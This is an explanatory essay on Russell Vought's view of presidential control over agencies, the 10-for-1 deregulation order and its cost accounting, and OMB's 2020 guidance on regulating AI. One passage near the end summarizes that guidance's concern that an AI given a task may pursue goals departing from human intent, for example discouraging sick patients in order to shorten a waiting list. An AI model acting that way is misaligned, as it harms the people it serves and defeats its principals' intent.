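# Russell Vought's deregulatory philosophy and its application to AI risk management

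## Vought's views on federal agencies and presidential control

Russell Vought is the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget, reviews federal rules and tells agencies how to manage themselves. He joined OMB as an adviser after the 2016 election and became deputy director, then acting director in 2019 and director in 2020. The Senate confirmed him as director for the second Trump administration on February 6, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Office of Management and Budget*. He still held the post in August 2026, when Raw Story's *Even Republicans are done with White House henchman's shenanigans* (2026) described Republican pushback over his handling of federal spending.

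Vought started out on Capitol Hill in the mailroom of Senator Phil Gramm, a Texas budget hawk. In 2010 he helped launch Heritage Action, which pressed congressional Republicans to vote more conservatively. While Trump was out of office, Vought founded a think tank, the Center for Renewing America. He also chaired the transition side of Project 2025, a plan by conservative groups for the next Republican administration. The investigative outlet ProPublica reported in a 2025 profile that he helped draft about 350 executive orders, regulations and other plans in that role.

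Vought's office, OMB, matters for AI because it can instruct nearly every agency at once. It issued guidance in 2020 on how agencies should regulate companies' AI, and memos in 2025 on how agencies should buy and use AI themselves. Vought, who is not a technology specialist, approaches AI with a general view of federal agencies that he has set out at length.

### How OMB steers agencies

Agencies act on the public mostly through rules and guidance. A rule, or regulation, has the force of law, and an agency must usually publish a draft and take comments before issuing one. Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or what it recommends, and it does not bind the public. OMB's memos to agencies are an unusual kind of guidance because they carry instructions from the president's own office to officials who work for him.

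Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) within OMB reviews significant draft rules before agencies issue them. An agency estimates the costs and benefits of its rule and sends the draft to OIRA, once as a proposal and again in final form. OIRA's staff examine the analysis. They also try to make sure that the policy fits the president's priorities, which can differ from what the analysis supports.

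OMB also controls the flow of money to agencies. Congress appropriates funds, and OMB releases them in installments called apportionments. Lester Cash, a former OMB employee, told ProPublica that agencies will agree to things "just to get the funnel to open back up."

Vought targets the administrative state, the body of agencies that make and enforce binding rules under powers delegated by Congress. Critics use the term for agencies they think escape elected control. Their clearest examples are independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress set up to act at some distance from the president. Congress put commissioners in charge of the FTC and allowed the president to fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Until 2025, independent agencies could also issue significant rules without sending them to OIRA for review.

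### The Project 2025 chapter

Vought's fullest statement of his view is *Executive Office of the President of the United States*, his 2023 chapter in Project 2025's governing plan, *Mandate for Leadership*. He starts from the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which vest the executive power in "a President." Vought argues that this power does not belong to departments, their staff or the outside groups that work with them.

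Vought claims that presidents do not actually control federal agencies. He says a new president finds a bureaucracy pursuing its own plans, or those of what he calls a radical "woke" faction. He blames Congress for giving agencies its lawmaking power, and also the idea that experts should be independent, which he thinks shields them from scrutiny. He adds that civil servants are nearly impossible to hold accountable.

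The remedy is OMB. Vought likens it to an air-traffic control system, which keeps policies flying in sync and can ground the ones that go off course. He argues that no other White House office has statutory tools strong enough to override an agency's bureaucracy. OMB's director should therefore be the "best, most comprehensive approximation of the President's mind" and should not act as an ambassador for OMB's career staff. Most of his recommendations follow from this:

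- Political appointees, rather than career officials, should sign apportionments. OMB made that change in Trump's first term and the Biden administration reversed it.
- OMB's general counsel should be "creative and fearless" in challenging legal precedents that protect the status quo.
- OIRA should review significant guidance as well as rules, and should review the independent agencies too.
- OIRA should have more money and staff, because its reviews tend to pay for themselves.

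Vought quotes James Madison's warning that gathering legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands is tyranny. He says this largely describes the modern executive branch, which writes policy, enforces it and often judges disputes about it, whether the bureaucracy or the president is in charge. Yet his remedy gives the president more control. He argues that a conservative president needs "self-denial" as well as boldness, and should use the bureaucracy to send power back to families, local governments and states. This depends on the president's restraint, because nothing in the Office of Management and Budget's role as an "air-traffic control system" would make a president give up power.

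The chapter mentions AI once, in a list of research priorities from Trump's first term that the next administration should re-examine and narrow. Vought also notes that OMB's chief information officer helps set policy on how agencies adopt technology. In the passage closest to AI risk, which concerns climate research, he distinguishes scientific risk assessment (working out how likely and how bad a harm is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it), and calls the latter the "exclusive domain of elected policymakers and the public." It would be a stretch to read an AI policy into that sentence, though it fits his broader view that experts may advise but elected officials decide. Vought thanks 28 contributors at the end, so some of the more technical passages may have begun with someone else.

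### Speeches, interviews and testimony

Vought has made the same case in stronger language when speaking to friendly audiences. In a private 2023 speech obtained by ProPublica, he said of federal employees, "We want the bureaucrats to be traumatically affected." At a Center for Renewing America conference in 2024, he described the country as in the late stages of a Marxist takeover. He also said there that his think tank was preparing legal arguments in advance so that Trump would not lose time in the Oval Office on fights over whether something was "legal or doable or moral." Some of this is surely rhetoric for supporters, but the underlying program closely matches the chapter.

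Vought gave the most detail in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, released on November 19, 2024, shortly before Trump nominated him. According to an unofficial transcript from The Singju Post (2024), he called OMB the "nerve center" of the government and said the new administration should first reject the notion of agency independence. "There are no independent agencies," he said. Congress may have viewed the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Communications Commission as independent, he argued, but they are not independent under the Constitution. He wanted the same principle to cover the Justice Department and even the officials who decide on government statistics. He also wanted to restore impoundment, a president's power to leave appropriated money unspent, and to make far more civil servants easy to fire. In Trump's first term, he had put 90% of OMB's staff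 in that category, partly to set an example.

Vought's testimony in 2026 was mostly about the budget. On April 15 he defended a proposed 10% cut to non-defense spending before the House Budget Committee (2026). On June 30 he appeared before a House Appropriations subcommittee. Its chairman noted that OMB wanted a 13.3% increase in its own budget, to $146.1 million, according to a transcript from the Environmental Protection Network (2026), a group of former environmental officials. Seeking more budget reviewers while cutting spending elsewhere is consistent with what Vought wrote about the value of OIRA's staff.

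Vought also made his clearest known spoken remark on AI, a slight one, at that June hearing. Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat from Washington State, asked about the review of federal grants. Vought answered that the White House was "working on technology, including AI," for use alongside agency policy officials to identify grants out of line with the administration's priorities, as FedScoop (2026) reported. He was describing AI as a tool for presidential control over spending. He did not indicate what he thinks about the risks of AI or how far government should regulate the companies that build it. He may have said more elsewhere, but his known views on AI policy come almost entirely from documents.

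### Control of agencies and the cost of rules

Vought believes that the president should control the agencies and that regulation should cost less, two commitments that people often conflate. In the chapter he asks for a stronger OIRA and "the least burdensome rules possible." Under a president who wants fewer rules, both commitments favor less regulation.

Vought's views on federal agencies and on presidential control supported the same actions at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. Trump made Vought its acting director on February 7, 2025. Within days Vought told its staff to stop work, and he later froze enforcement cases and planned to lay off more than 80% of employees. Steps like these can greatly reduce oversight of companies even if no rule is repealed.

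A president can also use control over agencies to regulate more. Vought told Carlson that Franklin Roosevelt pioneered the use of the budget office to control the bureaucracy, and Roosevelt's New Deal created several of the agencies that Vought wants to bring under presidential control. Vought himself proposes using government contracts to "push back against woke policies in corporate America," which means placing conditions on companies that want federal business. He also told Carlson that free-market instincts may make conservatives bad at judging companies that get too big, and named Facebook and Amazon. A president who agreed could use OIRA to speed up rules on technology companies, which would fit the role Vought describes for OMB.

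Efforts to limit regulation can also weaken presidential control. Vought supports the REINS Act, a bill that would require Congress to approve major rules before they take effect. The bill might well hold down costs, but it would do so by constraining the president along with the rest of the executive branch.

Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed on February 18, 2025, twelve days after Vought's confirmation, deals only with presidential control of agencies. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025) changes the definition of "agency" in Executive Order 12866 so that independent agencies must send their significant rules to OIRA, in draft and in final form. OMB's director sets performance standards for the heads of those agencies and reports to the president on their performance. He may also adjust the agencies' apportionments to stop them spending on particular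 activities, so far as the law allows. The president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law bind every employee of the executive branch. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

The order does not direct agencies to issue fewer or cheaper rules. An independent agency could issue an expensive new regulation and still comply, as long as the White House approved it. A separate order, Executive Order 14192, demands lower costs and is known for requiring agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one.

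Vought's chapter had called for OIRA review of independent agencies, so the order matches his published program. His influence is therefore likely, but not proven. The idea predates the chapter. In 2019, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that such review was permissible, and Vought cites its opinion.

### The constitutional case and the courts

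Lawyers call the doctrine behind these views the unitary executive theory. It holds that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, so anyone else who uses that power does so on the president's behalf and must answer to him. Voters can remove a president but not an FTC commissioner, so on this view the public can direct an agency only if the president can.

The main objection is that Congress creates the agencies and decides what powers they have, so it may also decide how far to insulate them from the president. The Constitution has no provision for removing officials apart from impeachment. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts that lawmakers then created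 many more agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence. Congress might never have given so much power to agencies that a president could run directly.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court largely agreed with Vought's position in *Trump v. Slaughter*, voting 6–3 to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The case arose from Trump's firing of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts began, as Vought does, from the first words of Article II, and inferred that the president must be able to remove at will any officer who wields executive power. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases and sues in federal court, and Roberts counted all of these as executive acts. He also cited the first Congress, whose members seemed to assume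 the president had the power of removal when they set up the first departments in 1789.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the historical record is far more mixed. She noted that the delegates who wrote the Constitution never debated removal and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887. She pressed hardest on the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court let the Fed's governors keep their protection from removal because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition." Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape a constitutional limit. Vought's position avoids this inconsistency. When Carlson raised the Fed, Vought said he saw no reason to exempt it from democratic control, although he added that Trump had not run on the issue.

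*Slaughter* strictly covers only the FTC, although the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The justices did not settle whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officers appointed by agency heads, and the ruling may also affect civil service protections. The case did not concern OIRA review, but commissioners who can be fired for defying the White House have little reason to fight OIRA over a draft rule.

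Vought's ideas on spending have much weaker legal support. Congress outlawed most impoundment in 1974, and the Government Accountability Office, a nonpartisan watchdog, found that OMB broke the law when Vought froze military aid to Ukraine in 2019. Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, told ProPublica that presidents lack the authority to withhold appropriated money and that this is "not a debate." In August 2025 Vought said that the White House could cancel nearly $5 billion in foreign aid by freezing it until the fiscal year ended. Senator Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, called that a "clear violation of the law."

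Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by taking back powers that it gave the commissions. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that a president would probably veto such a bill, so it would need two-thirds of both chambers. Lawmakers could also change the commissions' procedures, for instance by requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve any action. On a commission split along party lines, that would give the minority party's members a say, but it would slow the agency and sometimes paralyze it.

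## The 10-for-1 order and how it counts costs

Executive Order 14192 limits both how many rules agencies issue and how much those rules cost. President Trump signed it on January 31, 2025, six days before the Senate confirmed Vought as OMB director, and it is not publicly known whether Vought helped draft it. But the order leaves most of the important decisions to the OMB director.

### What the order requires

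The White House's 10-for-1 order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. "Regulation" covers guidance documents, memos and policy statements as well as formal rules.

The order sets a separate limit on costs. For fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, the net cost of new and repealed rules had to be "significantly less than zero," and OMB's director decided what met that standard. From fiscal 2026, the director sets a cap for each agency on the total net cost of its new and repealed rules that year. The director can set the cap to allow an increase in costs or to require a reduction.

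OMB's director can approve a rule that breaks the cap and can exempt whole categories of rules. He can also stop an agency from issuing a rule that is missing from the Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules. These powers suit the role Vought wants for OMB, but the director has to grant an exemption if the White House chief of staff or the deputy chief of staff for policy asks for one.

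Trump issued a milder version in his first term. Executive Order 13771, of January 30, 2017, required agencies to repeal two rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs in full. *The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement* (2020), a critical law review article, called that order "a radical experiment never before tried in the United States." The 2025 order raised the number of repeals from two to ten and, for its first year, required net savings rather than just a full offset of new costs.

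The 2025 order also brought back the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's manual for cost-benefit analysis, in place of the Biden administration's 2023 version. The two versions use different discount rates, which convert future costs and benefits into their value today. The 2023 manual used a default rate of 2 percent, while the 2003 manual requires agencies to show results at both 3 and 7 percent. Preventing $1 billion of harm 30 years from now is worth about $552 million today at 2 percent, but only about $131 million at 7 percent. The older manual therefore makes it harder for an agency to justify a rule against a distant harm, even before the 10-for-1 rule applies.

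### How M-25-20 counts rules and costs

Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of OIRA, issued the memo that put the order into practice, M-25-20, on March 26, 2025. Vought did not sign it. The order had assigned this guidance to OMB's director, so Clark presumably acted with Vought's approval, but the accounting choices may well have been Clark's own or his staff's.

Under *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), a regulatory action is a significant final rule or guidance document with total costs above zero. Significant rules include those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. A deregulatory action is any final action with total costs below zero, whether or not it is significant. An agency can therefore offset one major rule by simplifying ten forms. Clark warned agencies not to split a repeal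 into pieces to get extra credit, and OIRA can refuse the credit if they do.

To compare costs that fall in different years, agencies convert them into a present value at a 7 percent discount rate. OIRA also assumes that rules last forever unless an agency gives a good reason to think otherwise. For a cost that continues indefinitely, the calculation is short:

present value = annual cost / 0.07

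OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* uses two cases to explain why costs and savings are converted to present value. A permanent rule costing $200 million a year has a present value of $2.9 billion. Delaying a reporting requirement for one year saves $200 million only once, which is equivalent to $14 million a year. Without the conversion, an agency could use a one-time saving to cancel out a permanent cost.

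Agencies can bank surplus savings and surplus deregulatory actions as credits, which do not expire. In Clark's example, an agency takes ten deregulatory actions that save $200 million, uses them to offset a rule costing $150 million, and keeps $50 million for later. Departments can move credits freely among their own offices. An agency without enough credits can ask OMB's director in writing to consider a transfer from another agency.

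Benefits do not count toward the cap. If a safety rule prevents injuries, the avoided medical bills do not reduce its cost, and if the agency repeals the rule, the medical bills from new injuries do not reduce the savings. But when a rule permits a previously forbidden activity, M-25-20 generally treats it as deregulatory and counts the gains to buyers and sellers as savings. An agency could therefore get credit for the economic value of a newly permitted AI product, but not for the harm an AI safety rule prevents.

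Executive Order 12866 still applies, so agencies must assess a new rule's benefits and issue it only if those benefits justify its costs. The rule must also fit under the cap. Supporters of a cap argue that agencies, like households, choose more carefully on a budget, and that few officials would otherwise review old rules. But an agency may have to delay or drop a rule with benefits far above its costs because it has nothing suitable to repeal.

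### Exemptions

The order and M-25-20 provide several ways around the 10-for-1 rule:

- Rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions are fully exempt, as are rules on an agency's own organization and staff.
- In an emergency, an agency can usually issue the rule first and find the offsets later.
- Rules with an imminent deadline set by Congress or a court can also go ahead, but the agency must offset them as soon as practicable.
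- OIRA may exempt rules with trivial costs. Clark's example has a present value of $50,000, spread over many people.
- OIRA may also exempt a rule that saves the federal government a lot of money.

The national security exemption is narrower in M-25-20 than in the order. The agency's cost-benefit analysis must show that the rule's primary direct benefit is better national or homeland security. OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip public notice and comment. Good cause generally means that taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. For guidance, they must agree that applying the order itself would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest.

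### A hypothetical AI testing rule

Suppose an agency wants to require companies to test advanced AI models before release, and the tests would cost the industry $10.5 million a year indefinitely. Under OIRA's method, the present value of that cost at a 7 percent discount rate is $10.5 million / 0.07, or $150 million, so the agency needs ten deregulatory actions that together save at least $150 million. If the tests would prevent $1 billion of harm, that would help the agency justify the rule under Executive Order 12866, but it would not reduce the required offset.

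| How OIRA treats the hypothetical rule | Deregulatory actions needed | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, with no exemption | 10 | $150 million |
| Emergency | 10, usually later | $150 million, usually later |
| National security | None | None |
| Not significant | None | None |

The $150 million figure is slightly simplified because OIRA discounts later costs back to 2024. If companies began testing in 2027, the rule would count as about $122 million. OIRA discounts savings the same way. A generous cap could also allow some of the cost, though the agency would still need its ten actions.

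At $10.5 million a year, the rule falls far below the $100 million threshold for economic significance. OIRA would probably still call it significant, because mandatory AI testing raises novel policy issues. If OIRA did not, the agency would need no offsets.

The difficulty also depends on which agency writes the rule. The Treasury finished 118 deregulatory actions worth $128.6 billion in fiscal 2025, enough to offset eleven rules like this one. The Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI testing work, finished nine actions with no recorded savings. Commerce would have to complete a tenth action and find $150 million in savings, or ask Vought for a transfer.

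Suppose the tests check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If security is the primary direct benefit and OIRA accepts that there is good cause to skip public comment, the agency needs no offsets. An equally costly rule against consumer fraud would need ten. Good cause may be the harder condition to meet. An agency that has spent a year consulting companies on how to test their models would struggle to argue that it has no time for public comment, so a carefully prepared security rule could be denied the exemption that a rushed one would get.

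### The results for fiscal 2025

Agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory actions in fiscal 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1, according to OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*. Of the deregulatory actions, 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. OIRA estimated the savings at $211.8 billion, with about 83 percent coming from the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security.

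In a December announcement from the White House (2025), Vought said the administration had "blown far past the target 10-to-1 deregulatory ratio" and had saved more in under a year than in Trump's whole first term. Owens (2026), a supporter writing for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, read the figures the same way in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* and credited "disciplined regulatory review."

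*Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, pointed out that the ratio compares deregulatory actions of every size with only the significant new rules. The center concluded that "OIRA gamed its methodology to produce a higher ratio." It found that 428 of the deregulatory actions were guidance, policy letters and internal documents, which new administrations routinely reverse. Most of the other 218 removed obsolete text, such as rules for tobacco programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier.

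OIRA defends the method as an incentive for agencies to look for small burdens as well as large ones, since small repeals also earn credit. It says that Canada and the United Kingdom have used similar conventions. It also says that significant rules impose most of the measurable costs, so leaving out minor new rules should not distort the dollar figures much. The method is a reasonable way to encourage agencies to tidy up, but the 129-to-1 ratio does not measure how much regulation has shrunk. Agencies with zero recorded savings account for 108 of the 646 actions.

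The center's criticism of the savings is weaker. It attributes the Treasury's figure mainly to old tax rulings, some of them about provisions that Congress had repealed years before. But the White House credited $128.6 billion, essentially the Treasury's entire total, to one action by the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, which stopped requiring American companies to report their owners. The old tax rulings inflated the number of deregulatory actions but added almost nothing to the savings. The $128.6 billion leaves out any help that the ownership reports would have given to investigators tracing dirty money.

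At Homeland Security, $25.4 billion of the $47.7 billion came from letting airline passengers keep their shoes on at airport security. Among other repeals, the department ended a chemical security program whose legal authority had lapsed in 2023. OIRA has not published worksheets for each action, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining $22.3 billion came from ending that program.

Agencies issued 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Presidents tend to rush out rules in their last year, so first years are a fairer comparison. Biden issued 70 in his first year, Obama 54, and Trump 23 in the first year of his first term. The center judged that the slowdown in new rules was real and made up most of the "deregulation."

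At least one of the 646 actions concerned AI. The Labor Department withdrew a 2024 bulletin on how wage and hour law applies to AI and automated systems at work, according to the list in OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*. The department's 26 actions had no recorded savings, so this withdrawal counted toward the ratio but did not visibly add to the $211.8 billion.

### Fiscal 2026 so far

In *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, OIRA promised to release the fiscal 2026 caps later. As of early December, neither the caps nor a final accounting for the year, which ended on September 30, 2026, appears to be public, so it is hard to judge whether the caps have restrained any agency. In OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), Mark Paoletta, the OMB lawyer then doing the OIRA administrator's job, projected savings of $1.5 trillion.

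Outside counts are partial. The American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), from a center-right think tank, found 70 deregulatory and 11 regulatory rules between October 1, 2025, and July 2, 2026. That is well short of ten to one, but the forum counts only published rules with a measurable economic effect, and OIRA's total will probably include many smaller actions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) used the same category for both sides, the costliest completed rules, and found 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory actions. The institute favors deregulation but concluded that the administration had not yet demonstrated ten for one.

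The American Action Forum put net savings at $1.1 trillion. All but about $18 billion came from the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) repeal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and of the vehicle emissions standards that depended on it. Trump said the repeal would save $1.3 trillion, but the official analysis also estimated costs ranging from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026). At the high end, the costs would exceed the savings. M-25-20 allows this kind of gap because it treats fuel savings as a benefit, so if a repeal leads drivers to buy more fuel, the extra spending does not reduce the savings the agency reports.

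By October the EPA was claiming that deregulation had saved more than $1.6 trillion, as WMAL reported in *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026). Farber (2026) called the claim "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*.

### Faster repeals and AI drafting

In October 2025, OIRA shortened its reviews of deregulatory actions with another memo, M-25-36. Executive Order 12866 ordinarily gives OIRA up to 90 days to review a draft rule. M-25-36 sets a presumptive limit of 28 days, or 14 days when an agency skips public comment to repeal a rule it considers plainly unlawful. Shorter reviews leave OIRA's staff less time to check the savings an agency claims.

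Agencies have begun using AI to find rules to cut and to draft the paperwork. The Treasury has reported a tool that does both, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Transportation Department planned to write rules with Google's Gemini and to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. One official there thought Gemini could produce a draft rule in 20 minutes, Undark (2026) reported.

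The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have used a tool called SweetREX, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports stronger regulation. It is unclear whether Vought, as the bureau's acting director, chose or approved the tool. An AI tool had written all of the bureau's deregulatory drafts, according to a government presentation described by The Washington Post in July 2025. OIRA's accounting for that fiscal year lists no completed action from the bureau, so those drafts were apparently not yet final.

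A HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, including wrongly concluding that the people who wrote some regulations had misunderstood the law. A reviewer who knows the statute can catch such a mistake. But experts at a July 2025 event covered by Government Executive (2025) worried that staff would trust an answer because it sounded confident, and that many of the government's technology workers had already left.

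By mid-2026 the argument had moved to what agencies should disclose. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Agencies must give reasons for repealing a rule, as they must for issuing one, and a court can strike down a repeal if the reasons are arbitrary. Supporters of AI drafting expect it to give regulators more technical capacity and make public participation easier, according to a 2026 post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Skeptics fear it will displace human judgment and produce biased or arbitrary rules.

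Agencies often buy AI under federal purchasing rules meant for ordinary commercial products, and those rules are poorly suited to making a company reveal its training data or audit logs. Another post on Notice & Comment argued that an agency generally cannot buy a model this way and also meet the legal requirements for rulemaking. That may be too strong, since an agency could publish its instructions to the model, the model's output and its staff's corrections without knowing how the company trained the model.

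M-25-20 gives agencies another reason to keep such records. Under Clark's instructions, an agency's rationale for a repeal cannot include the need to offset a new rule. If an agency asks an AI tool for ten rules to cut and then has it draft the justifications, agency officials will need to show that they had their own reasons for the repeals.

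## Guidance on regulating companies' AI, from 2020 to 2026

The fullest statement on AI risk issued under Vought's name is M-21-06, an OMB memo he signed on November 17, 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. In the memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020) told agencies how to decide whether to regulate the AI that companies develop and use. It does not cover the government's own AI.

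In Executive Order 13859, issued in February 2019, Trump had ordered OMB's director to produce this guidance in coordination with the White House offices for science, domestic policy and economics. Vought is responsible for the memo, but those offices or OMB's staff may have shaped its details more than he did. He addressed it to independent agencies as well as ordinary departments, which fits his view that both answer to the president.

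### The tests for a new rule

An agency must first decide whether federal regulation is necessary. Under the technical guidance that OMB (2020) attached to the memo, it starts by identifying the problem, which could be a market failure, such as buyers knowing much less than sellers, or a need to protect privacy, prevent discrimination or strengthen national security. The agency then checks whether existing federal, state or local rules, or private companies, already deal with the problem. If the country does not need a single standard, the agency should consider not regulating.

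Next, the agency compares the AI's risk with the risk of doing without it. For example, a self-driving car's risk of crashing has to be compared with a human driver's. If the AI reduces the overall risk, regulations "presumably should permit that application." Agencies do not have to mitigate every foreseeable risk. If the AI does not replace anything, they should still consider the risks and costs of not using it.

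Finally, the agency estimates the benefits and costs of each way of regulating. It should measure them in dollars and in physical units, such as accidents avoided, and describe whatever it cannot measure. It should also consider who gains and who loses. Today, an AI rule could pass every test in M-21-06 and still put the agency over its cost cap, which doesn't count benefits.

In its best-known passage, M-21-06 warns agencies against taking a precautionary approach, which means restricting a technology until someone shows that it is safe, and expecting AI to meet "an impossibly high standard." Vought preferred "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" aimed at specific, identifiable risks. Few people would defend an impossibly high standard, so the disagreement is about what to do when there is little evidence either way. M-21-06 puts the burden of proof on the agency proposing a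 rule, not on the company.

That works fairly well for a product whose failures are frequent, visible and small, because evidence builds up before the damage does, but much less well for a rare catastrophe. In its technical guidance, OMB tells agencies to expect some risk from "not knowing what is currently unknown," but gives them no method for weighing it.

### A case with different errors

In a hypothetical example, hospitals want to use an AI to look for cancer in scans. Among 10,000 patients, human readers miss 50 cancers and the AI misses 40. But most of the AI's misses are among a group of 1,000 patients whose type of scan was rare in its training data.

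| Who reads the scans | Cancers missed in the group of 1,000 | Cancers missed among the other 9,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| AI | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Human readers for the group, AI for the others | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The AI lowers the total risk, so under the memo's presumption, regulators should permit it. A ban would mean ten more missed cancers. But an agency that looked only at the total would overlook that the AI is six times as dangerous as a human reader for the group of 1,000.

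Under the memo, the agency should also consider whether an AI "will change the type of errors created by the system," how its effects are distributed and whether it discriminates. A rule requiring a human reader for the group of 1,000, at $50 a scan, would cost $50,000 and prevent 25 missed cancers compared with using the AI for everyone, or $2,000 per missed cancer prevented. The rule would almost certainly pass a cost-benefit test. The agency would still have to ask whether it was necessary, since hospitals might adopt the same practice on their own to avoid lawsuits.

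The example is easy because someone has already measured the errors. In practice, a hospital may not know that the AI does badly on a small group until patients have been harmed, and a single model used in a thousand hospitals would make the same mistake in all of them. An agency could require companies to test for such errors before release, but it would need evidence of a specific risk to justify the requirement, and the tests might be the only way to get that evidence.

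### Tiers of risk and voluntary standards

OMB's technical guidance calls for a tiered approach, in which an agency decides how strictly to regulate based on the degree of risk and the consequences of success or failure. For low-risk AI, the agency can do nothing, educate consumers or require companies to disclose information. For higher-risk AI, it should consider whether backup systems are available, how people would detect a failure and what "capability control methods" could limit the system when it goes wrong. The guidance does not define the number of tiers or the boundaries between them, so two agencies could put the same system in different tiers.

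Agencies should also look for alternatives to rules. They can grant waivers, run pilot programs that protect companies from penalties, or publish guidance. They must give preference to voluntary consensus standards, which are technical standards that companies and other interested parties develop together. Before proposing a rule, they should also consider relying on private certification. If they regulate, they should set a level of performance and let companies decide how to reach it, because rules about a system's design would soon be out of date.

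The preference for voluntary standards predates Vought. In 1995, Congress told agencies to use such standards in place of the government's own wherever practical. Voluntary standards can adapt quickly and draw on expertise that agencies lack, but a company can ignore them, and large companies may write them to suit themselves. The memo addresses the second problem by telling agencies not to help incumbents entrench themselves, but it does less to address companies ignoring the standards.

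The technical guidance also connected AI policy to Executive Order 13771, Trump's two-for-one order of 2017. Agencies reviewing their old rules were supposed to look for barriers to AI whose benefits outweigh its harms, and remove them through "deregulatory actions." They could then use those actions to offset new rules, which gave them another reason to remove the barriers.

### AI goals and human intent

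A passage in the technical guidance describes a risk close to what AI safety researchers call misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people wanted. OMB wrote that when people delegate decisions to an AI, the system may pursue its goals in ways that depart from the "original human intent" and harm privacy, civil rights, security or safety. For instance, an AI told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might discourage sick people from joining it.

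OMB compared this with other kinds of delegation. A manager who hands a task to an employee also risks getting something other than what he asked for, so existing ways of managing risk remain relevant. But OMB acknowledged that delegating to people is only partly similar, and that AI may place new demands on existing methods. It did not propose a specific safeguard for misalignment. The passage is weak evidence that Vought himself worries about misaligned AI, because it is unclear who wrote it.

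The memo is about "narrow" AI, which performs specialized tasks. The comparison test suits such systems well, because a program that reads scans can be compared with the person it replaces. A general-purpose model has no single predecessor. It might replace a typist in one office and a programmer in another, and help a third user build a weapon he could not have built alone. An agency can still apply the test to each use, but the total risk of releasing the model comes from all its uses, which fall under many agencies or, in some cases, none.

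### Brookings's criticism

Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, published soon after the memo, praised the focus on risk, the cooperation with standards bodies and the decision to treat each sector separately. It criticized Vought for saying a lot about protecting innovation and too little about harm. AI can make discrimination systematic, shift power from workers and consumers to companies, and make it harder for people to challenge decisions in court.

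Brookings also objected to how the memo uses its ten principles, which include fairness, transparency and public trust. The principles are sensible, but the memo makes them a checklist that agencies must work through before they can regulate. Brookings feared this would discourage rules that were already needed, such as safety rules for self-driving cars. It also doubted that OIRA's small staff had the expertise to judge AI rules.

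The memo's best answer is that regulation can do harm too. A badly designed rule can delay an AI that would have prevented accidents or reduced human bias, and the people this harms are less visible than the victims of a faulty product. The memo also allows for new rules, and accepts that a rule that reduces accidents can increase public trust and so help the AI industry grow. Executive Order 12866 already required agencies to show a need for any significant rule, so a checklist for AI departed less from existing practice than Brookings implied.

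The template for the plans agencies had to send OIRA supports Brookings, though. It has a section for regulations that inhibit AI and another for planned rules, but none for harms that existing rules fail to prevent. An agency could complete it without considering whether people needed more protection.

### The missing agency plans

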